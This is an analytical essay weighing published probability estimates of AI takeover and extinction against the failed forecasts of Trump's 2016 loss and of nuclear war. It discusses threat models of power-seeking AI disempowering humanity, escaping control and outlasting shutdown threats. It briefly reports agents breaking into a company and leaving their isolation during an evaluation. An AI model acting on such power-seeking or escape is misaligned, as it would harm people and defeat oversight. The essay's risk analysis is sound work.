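Events have not yet tested any estimate of catastrophe from advanced AI, so critics have to examine how forecasters reached their estimates. Three published estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive steps are low: about 5% for an AI takeover before 2070, 2.6% for AI ever killing or disempowering everyone because its goals went wrong, and 0.4% for transformative AI arriving by 2043. People who think these estimates are too low often cite Silver's 2% for Trump. The comparison is fair only if the estimates share the faults of the failed forecasts: probabilities that ignore earlier steps, an overlooked common cause, missing routes, or a habit of choosing numbers near the middle.

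### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered a scenario in which people build powerful AI agents and lose control of them, and the agents permanently take power from humanity. By powerful agents he meant systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He gave each of six premises a probability conditional on the ones before it, then multiplied the probabilities.

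Two reviewers put their own numbers on the same premises. One was a forecaster. The other was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Forecaster | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% |
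| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 100% |
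| Product | 5% | 30% | 69% |

Soares argued that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^*n*. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between them. Soares worried that this estimate came mostly from the method.

The table is evidence against this. All three people used the same premises, and their answers differ thirteenfold because they disagree about AI, most of all about how hard safe agents are to build and whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of power. Carlsmith also gave separate reasons for each number, whereas Silver used 50% throughout. But five of Carlsmith's six figures lie between 40% and 80%, so a tendency to choose middling probabilities may have lowered his result somewhat.

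Carlsmith had read Yudkowsky's criticism and tried to check whether it applied to his own estimate. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. If using six premises had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one, but it gave a slightly lower one. The check is weak, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and guessed that he had not fully avoided the problem.

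Carlsmith also restated the argument as a list of ways to escape catastrophe, which together have a probability of about 95%. Soares replied that this was the same multiplication in a different form. He wanted a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive, such as enough time, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but pointed out that humanity might survive without having all three.

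### Would earlier premises change the later ones?

Silver's clearest mistake was to keep the last stages at 50% after Trump had passed the first four. If Carlsmith made the same mistake with his last three premises, correcting it would raise his estimate from 5% to at most 21%. That is the product of his first three premises (65% × 80% × 40%), and it assumes the last three are certain once the first three have come true. To reach an estimate as high as Soares's, a reader must also disagree with Carlsmith about how hard it is to build safe agents.

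A smaller correction seems more likely. With 80% for the trillion dollars of damage and 70% for the loss of power, the estimate becomes 11%. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising his number for the loss of power, because a world that suffers such damage may be more likely to lose control altogether than he had allowed. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note includes no new figures for the premises, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the link between damage and loss of power.

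Soares thought that if the first few stages of a story come true, whatever led someone to pick those stages was probably right about the rest. Carlsmith answered that a good breakdown should make any common cause a separate premise. If Trump's chances depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should have asked whether he was one, while allowing that he might win even if he wasn't. For AI, the possible common causes he listed were a sudden jump in AI abilities, general incompetence in society's response, and Yudkowsky being right about the subject. He doubted that the technical difficulty of making AI safe had much to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well society responds.

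The possibility that the pessimists are right is easy to include. Someone who is 90% confident in Carlsmith's 5%, and gives a 10% chance that Soares's 77% is the right figure, should put the risk at 12%:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.122

This person would be giving a much higher number than Carlsmith did, even though they think he is probably right.

Unlike in Trump's campaign, an earlier step toward AI catastrophe may make later ones less likely by provoking resistance. If AI agents did a trillion dollars of damage, frightened governments might stop the technology, making a complete loss of human power less likely. Carlsmith thought a severe enough disaster would have this effect, and cited the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares expected society to squander any warning, as he thought it was doing with the lessons of Covid-19. He also doubted there would be a warning, because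 he thought few AI systems could do that much damage without being able to kill everyone. Whether 40% is too low for the fifth premise depends largely on which of them is right.

### Routes that the six premises leave out

Carlsmith accepted that his product was a lower bound, even for takeovers by AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In his reply to Soares, he doubted that they made up close to half of the risk. If they made up half, his 5% would become 10%. He also left out catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, so his figure doesn't cover the total risk from AI.

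The forecaster who reached 30% thought the framing lowered people's estimates. Asking whether AI will disempower humanity leads readers to picture one system or a small group, but humanity is safe only if no developer ever releases a system that could do it. If ten developers each have an independent 95% chance of avoiding that, the chance that all ten avoid it is 60%. The forecaster suggested asking how likely humanity is to reach a point where such a release is no longer a serious danger. Carlsmith agreed that this mattered and that he could have stressed it more, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would raise too many other questions.

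Some criticism of Carlsmith's report was inaccurate. Yudkowsky described it as giving only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Other writers pointed out that the premise is about whether there will be strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems, and he accepted the correction. One of them still thought the report had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, and put the premise at 90 to 95%. Another couldn't think of a definition of "strong incentives" that the world had not already met, and offered to bet on it. The dispute makes little difference to Carlsmith's total, which rises only from 5.1% to 6.1% if the premise is raised from 80% to 95%.

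Carlsmith claimed little precision for his estimate. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Soares's 69% is above both ranges.

### Bentham's Bulldog and the 2.6 percent

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reached a lower figure in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance that each would work if the earlier ones had failed.

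| What could prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training gives them acceptable goals | 70% | 30% |
| Better methods give them acceptable goals | 70% | 30% |
| People see AI attempt something terrible and shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

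The numbers in the right-hand column multiply to 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had explicitly conditioned each number on the failure of the earlier safeguards. He said Silver's forecast was different because a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass them all, whereas better methods might well succeed even where ordinary training had failed. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply.

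Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes good but replied that calling a number conditional doesn't make it so. The blogger's third stage assumes that ordinary training has already failed, yet the reasons given for optimism there included steering AI with reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted behaviour and is part of ordinary training. Harms asked why the two stages were separate. Combined, the two 70% estimates amount to a 91% chance of giving AI acceptable goals, a bolder claim than either appears to be alone.

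A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 75% chance that giving AI acceptable goals is easy and a 25% chance that it is hard. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 90% chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each has a 70% chance, as in the table. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably hard, and the chance that better methods work falls to 30%. Both then fail 21% of the time instead of 9%, and the blogger's 2.6% becomes 6%. The model assumes a strong common cause, so 6% isn't a better estimate than his, but it illustrates how his estimate could rise if his second 70% wasn't fully conditional on ordinary training failing.

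Harms also objected to the blogger's use of the "outside view", a general sense of how uncertain such claims are, to justify doubt about each step. He imagined someone using it the same way to give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. Each number would sound reasonable, but together they would imply a 63% chance of destruction.

Harms's list of missing routes included one rogue AI among many well-behaved ones, a gradual loss of influence to AI systems, and people using AI to commit some horrific act. The blogger had accounted for deliberate misuse in a separate figure of about 8% for catastrophes that AI causes in other ways. If the outcomes behind his two figures can't both happen, his total is nearly 11%, four times the figure people quote.

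A reader defended the blogger in a reply to *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's essay, by citing a 2024 survey of thousands of AI experts whose median estimate was 5%. The reader thought the blogger's 2.6% was fairly close to that and added that expert forecasters put the risk below 1%. The survey makes it less likely that multiplying probabilities pushed the blogger's answer far below what he would have guessed directly, but it doesn't show that his steps were sound, and the experts may be wrong too.

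### Ten steps to transformative AI

The longest of the three lists comes from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. To count as transformative, artificial general intelligence (AGI) had to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean at most $25 an hour, including the cost of any robot bodies the work needs.

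| Step, given the ones above it | Chance | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
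| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders conceded that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and checked for two of Yudkowsky's errors. To avoid missing routes, they kept the steps general and assumed no particular AI design. They also gave examples of how conditioning had changed their numbers. If AGI seems close, companies will build chip factories much faster than now, which raises the chance of the fifth step. But governments will be more likely to regulate and rivals more likely to go to war, which lowers the chances of two later steps.

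The forecasters calculated the 16% for running costs rather than picking a middling number. They estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. To match the brain on cost, AI would therefore have to use only about a thousandth of the computing they thought a brain does. They gave an 80% chance that AI's computing needs would be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, above or below. On a bell curve with that spread, the chance of needing a thousandth or less is about 17%.

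That makes the number easy to criticise. If the estimate of how much computing the brain does were a thousand times too high, the same method would put the number at about 50%, and the final answer would rise from 0.4% to 1.2%.

The cost of running AI and the number of chips it needs also both depend on how much computing it takes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought production would be easy if AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If AI is already cheap to run, it probably needs little computing, so the fifth step should be easier. The 46% may already allow for this, and a critic should check that before raising it. Raising it to 90% would double the result to 0.8%. Likewise, if one crisis would cause all five derailments, the chance of avoiding them would be 70% instead of 38%, and the result would be 0.7%.

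None of the ten steps was settled by October 2026. The last five can't turn out well until the deadline passes or transformative AI arrives, because a war or a depression could still derail AI development. There is more evidence about the algorithms. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to four tasks that AI had not solved: walking, simulating a worm with 302 neurons, driving and radiology. They also collected 31 predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive, and all 27 whose dates had passed were too optimistic. But by July 2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. That is some reason to raise the 60% estimate for algorithms, but little evidence about robots, chip factories or electricity.

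Treating the algorithms as certain gives an estimate of 0.7%, and treating fast learning as certain too gives 1.7%. Treating all of the first three steps as certain gives 10%, the bottom of the judges' range. Software progress is therefore not enough to refute the paper unless it also makes AI cheap to run.

The 0.4% would be misleading as the chance that dangerous AI exists by 2043, because it leaves out one way AI could be dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that a superintelligent system might threaten humanity by doing one exceptional thing, such as designing a deadly virus, however much its labour cost.

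### How far the comparison with Trump goes

Some low estimates are right. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is the correct way to judge it, though he adds that if you then won the lottery, you should start to suspect that the predictor knew something.

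One famous failure can't show how much to raise every stepwise estimate to correct for the fallacy. Silver's later figure of 10 to 15% was five to seven and a half times his original 2%. The same adjustment would raise Carlsmith's 5% to between 25 and 38%, and the forecaster's 30% to more than 100%.

The inputs may also be too high. If a reader of Carlsmith's report puts the chance that safe agents are much harder to build at 20% instead of 40%, the overall risk estimate falls to 2.6%. Trump's nomination is not evidence for either the 20% or the 40%.

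Trump's nomination gives critics good reason to ask forecasters what they expect the world to look like once the earlier steps have happened, and whether they have used the same argument twice. Harms did this for the blogger's third stage, and Carlsmith for his own fifth premise. If the answers reveal a fault, a critic can change the probability for that step and multiply again. For the three estimates here, the corrections that seem easiest to defend roughly double the result, which still leaves Carlsmith's and the blogger's estimates far below Soares's.

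## Do the failed nuclear forecasts discredit high estimates of AI risk?

Critics of low AI risk estimates cite the 2% that Silver gave Trump. Critics of high estimates cite the nuclear war that never came. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Eminent people expected a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War and could name many ways for it to start.
2. It never happened.
3. So warnings of that kind are unreliable.
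4. Warnings about AI are of that kind.
5. So high estimates of the risk from AI deserve little weight.

Many eminent people expected a nuclear catastrophe, and it did not happen. However, Russell and Schell argued mainly that there was no alternative, and Morgenthau named no routes to catastrophe. Whether these failed forecasts discredit high estimates of AI risk depends on whether they make all such warnings unreliable, and on how closely the warnings about AI resemble the nuclear ones.

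### Who makes the argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) extends his case against nuclear alarm to AI. He reviews earlier fears, from British politicians' belief that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, through the warnings of Morgenthau and Schell, to alarm about Japan, China and terrorism. As those threats subsided, he writes, the alarmists were left with AI. He also agrees with a New York Times editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. That weakens his argument. If restraint prevented nuclear war, the nuclear record is reassuring about AI only if people also restrain AI, as many of the people he calls alarmists are asking them to do.

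In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor describes a recurring pattern in which intellectuals show that some technology could in principle destroy civilisation, and then they or their popularisers leap to the claim that it will do so soon. He accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits, and one of his examples was partly right. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. The war came within seven years, and bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. The war killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the 17th century.

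James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, makes the argument more bluntly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years by Lewis's count, so the pundit overstated the toll, but the pandemic arrived almost at once. Lewis also says that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever to pose a real existential threat. If he is right, the most famous failed forecasts, those of nuclear war, warned of a real danger that people escaped, and they don't belong on a list of panics.

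Others make the same argument with different examples. Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 fears about technology, and replies that the world's population has since tripled and its economy has grown fivefold. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* attacks the people giving the warnings, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who now worries about AI as well as the climate.

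### Which AI forecasts would the nuclear record count against?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that "not unreasonable".

If someone in 1949 had likewise given nuclear war a 10% chance in every decade, or about 1% a year, the long peace since then would be only weak evidence against that estimate. So the nuclear record can't discredit Hubinger's estimate by analogy, even if the two dangers are exactly alike. The analogy does count against near-certainty, such as the 99.99% that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

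*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) collects three current warnings that have deadlines. The last column gives the odds by which a period without the event would favour a sceptic who thought it practically impossible.

| Warning | Deadline | Odds in the sceptic's favour |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AI matches the researchers at an AI company | End of 2027 | No probability given |
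| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher: about 20% that misaligned AI ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | November 2027 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Hubinger: over 10% that AI kills everyone | 2036 | At least 1.1 to 1 |

Mueller complains that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who said 10% will be free to claim that they were "90 percent right". They will be free to do so, because only centuries of survival would count heavily against a forecast of 10% a decade.

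The sceptics' comparisons can also be less reassuring than they sound. Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, told Axios that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". If Hellman's estimate of 1% a year for nuclear war is right, and "a lot less" means a tenth, the risk from AI is 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. LeCun gave no number, however, and may think nuclear war is much less likely than Hellman does.

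### Choosing which past warnings to count

Scott Alexander replied to this kind of argument in 2024 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that people have raised false alarms but have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. A sceptic who argues from false alarms therefore has to show that they are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thought nobody had done this, and that it might be impossible. He admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. For example, he had once liked the story that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. The story shows that some supposedly impossible things turn out to be possible, but that is hardly evidence about superintelligent AI.

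algon33, in *The doomers were right*, argues that even the warnings people now laugh at often came true. Coffee houses did help to breed revolutions, and machines did put textile workers out of work. This is a good answer to anyone who says that such warnings are always wrong. It gives no support to a warning of extinction, because those harms were of a completely different size.

Nobody seems to have counted past predictions of technological doom. *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that its writer asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of them and found none.

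Landau-Taylor's essay can serve as a rough substitute. It covers seven popular fears: industrial war, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming. The rule that matched Silver's revised odds for Trump gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. Counting all seven fears as failures gives 1/9, or 11%, which is about Hubinger's figure. Reaching 1% would take 98 failures.

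That 11% isn't a good estimate of AI risk either. The rule starts from even odds, which is far too high for the end of civilisation, and the seven fears overlap, since nuclear winter requires a nuclear war. But seven cases can't bring an estimate from even odds to well below 10%, so a sceptic who wants a figure that low must have started with a low one. Including a wider class of predictions would raise the estimate because, as Alexander points out, plenty of predictions of mass death have come true.

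### Can anyone justify a number?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all of these calculations. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability only with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgement. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before, and there is no theory for AI like the one that lets astronomers estimate how often large asteroids strike from the frequency of small impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

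A good record on other questions cannot settle whom to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to identify the exaggerator under a common scoring rule. The number is that large because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. No one has a thousand questions about catastrophes to score, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds in practice.

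They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules also penalize forecasters far more for giving almost no chance to an event that happens than for mildly exaggerating the chance of one that doesn't. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how much to lower the estimates.

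A reader of their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. He agreed with them that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates. The hotline of 1963, for example, was worth having whether the yearly risk of nuclear war was 0.1% or 5%. A policy with large downsides, such as banning the release of powerful models, is harder to justify without some estimate of the risk. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they allow others to hold forecasters to account. This works much better for forecasts of AI's abilities, which can soon be checked, than for forecasts of extinction.

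Hinton seems to agree with the sceptics. He has given such a probability himself, but he told CNN that anyone who does so is making a wild guess.

### Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel looked for false alarms among Yudkowsky's own past forecasts. Yudkowsky's warnings have influenced many others, and by 2022 he thought it virtually certain that misaligned AI would kill everyone. In 1999, aged about 20, he had expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed human abilities, probably around 2008 or 2010.

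In 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that civilisation would keep changing until people either created superintelligence or wiped themselves out, even if that took a billion years. Like Russell, he allowed for only two lasting outcomes and thought the choice was near.

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked. He later explained that he had used the first ones that came to mind, after reading old documents and forming a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record. He still thought they showed Yudkowsky's bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Another researcher replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for breaking new ground, because people with clean records have mostly made no big claims. Garfinkel answered that being an original thinker is different from having reliable probabilities.

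Yudkowsky's failed forecasts were mostly wrong about dates. The nanotechnology never arrived, so nothing tested whether it would have killed everyone. The failures are a reason to distrust his sense of timing, and a weaker reason to distrust his view of what a dangerous technology would do once it existed. Other people have made the opposite mistake about timing, as the superforecasters did when they expected AI to succeed at the mathematical olympiad later than it did. The nuclear forecasters were wrong about what would happen once the weapons existed, since the catastrophe didn't happen even after countries had built thousands of them.

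### Do long lists of dangers inflate the estimate?

TFD objected that small exaggerations add up in many-route arguments. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 2% chance, the total chance of catastrophe is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, a seemingly trivial difference, gets 40%.

Pessimists about AI sometimes make the same kind of argument about safeguards. While AI systems are weaker than people, developers can find and correct their faults. Once the systems are stronger, correction may be impossible, so every precaution has to work the first time. Suppose that 24 things change between the two situations, and that developers have a 95% chance of handling each. If the chances are independent, developers handle all 24 only 29% of the time, which makes catastrophe 71% likely. For a 90% chance of success, they would need a 99.6% chance of handling each change. Few people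 would assign 99.6% to an untested precaution, so a long enough list makes disaster look likely whether or not it is. This is Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, except that splitting the problem into steps here makes safety look improbable instead of catastrophe.

The answer changes if the precautions share a common cause of failure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that ordinary training produces AI whose good behaviour carries over to new situations, in which case each precaution works 99.9% of the time. Otherwise, each works 51% of the time. Each precaution still has a 95% chance of working overall, but the chance that all 24 work is now 88%. The 24 dangers are nearly a single danger, that good behaviour learned in training fails to carry over. Someone could once have made a similar list for AI image generators, which had to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours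 go together. Those problems were largely one problem, and image generators have since been built.

The pessimists' list also assumes that any single failure would cause catastrophe. If two independent safeguards are each 95% reliable and catastrophe requires both to fail, its probability is 0.25%. Cappelen and colleagues assumed that catastrophe requires all four of their layers of protection to fail. A forecaster has to say which failures the other safeguards would catch.

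Some routes are separate, however, such as an AI escaping its developers' control and a person ordering an obedient AI to help build a biological weapon. Training that makes AI more obedient reduces the first risk and may increase the second, so preventing one is no reason to expect to prevent the other, and the probability that at least one happens is nearly the sum of the two. The same is true if many developers use different methods, because one company's success is little evidence that the next will succeed.

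Learning that one safeguard worked should make someone more confident about the next if developers prevented the problem before it appeared. If they fixed three problems only after each caused trouble, there is little reason to expect them to prevent a fourth, and if the fourth is an AI too powerful to correct, they won't be able to fix it afterwards.

### Nuclear war and AI compared

Mueller's argument that Soviet leaders never wanted a major war is the strongest reason to think that Cold War forecasters overestimated the danger. Nobody running an AI company wants a catastrophe either, but an AI system could escape control without anyone wanting it to. In this respect the risk resembles the false alarms of 1960 and 1983 more than a planned attack. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls today's AI leaders the Herman Kahns of our time. But Kahn advised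 governments that controlled the weapons, whereas AI companies build the systems and largely decide when to release them.

Deterrence also applies poorly to AI. A government that launched its missiles could expect to lose its own cities. People can threaten to shut an AI down, but the threat works only while they can carry it out, and only if shutdown would frustrate the system's goals. Using a hydrogen bomb earns no money, but using AI does, so companies have a reason to use more powerful systems in more places.

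One difference between nuclear weapons and AI favours sceptics of high AI risk estimates. The Cold War arsenals could have killed hundreds of millions of people on any day, whereas the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. A catastrophe of that kind would first require much more capable AI. But years without a catastrophe before such AI exists are weak evidence about what happens afterwards, just as the years before 1945 are no evidence about the safety of nuclear weapons. They count mainly against forecasts that dangerous systems would arrive soon.

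AI's partial failures have been easier to see than nuclear ones. The public learned of the Soviet nuclear torpedoes off Cuba only decades later. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Within weeks METR, which tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. Kahn expected small nuclear accidents to frighten people into reform in this way. Pessimists doubt that lessons from AI systems people can still stop will apply to ones they can't, and no incident so far can settle that.

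Governments had decades to add weapon locks, hotlines and treaties, and even a large nuclear war would probably have left survivors who could learn from it. If an AI permanently took control, people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Safeguards may also be harder to enforce before that point, because anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them, whereas inspectors can count missiles. Restraint has worked unevenly even with weapons. Between the world wars, fear of another war helped to create the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, but these did not prevent the Second World War.

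### What carries over

Russell's forecast failed because he left out the possibility of a long nuclear stand-off, and AI forecasters can make the same mistake. The AI Futures Project describes one future in which AI kills nearly everyone and another in which people build superintelligence slowly and safely by 2040. It also describes a third in which people never build superintelligence, but considers it unrealistic. According to Wennerberg, the project regards some version of superintelligence as inevitable. Decades of powerful but restricted AI, which governments neither abolish nor lose control of, would more closely resemble the nuclear stand-off. A forecaster who gives that outcome no chance should explain why.

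The Cold War also provides a reason to insist on dates. Landau-Taylor recounts that after critics took *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, as a prediction of doom in 2027, the project explained that 2027 was only its most likely year and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Yudkowsky now avoids dates, which protects him from another failure like the one of 1999 but leaves his warning as hard to score as Morgenthau's.

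The failed nuclear forecasts justify some discount on high estimates of AI risk, but nobody can calculate the size of that discount from them. Suppose a reader thinks that people who put the risk at 10% are equally likely to be right or to be exaggerating tenfold. The reader should then put the risk at 5.5%, the average of 10% and 1%. To get down to 2%, the reader would have to be 89% sure of the exaggeration, and one averted war is not enough evidence for that.
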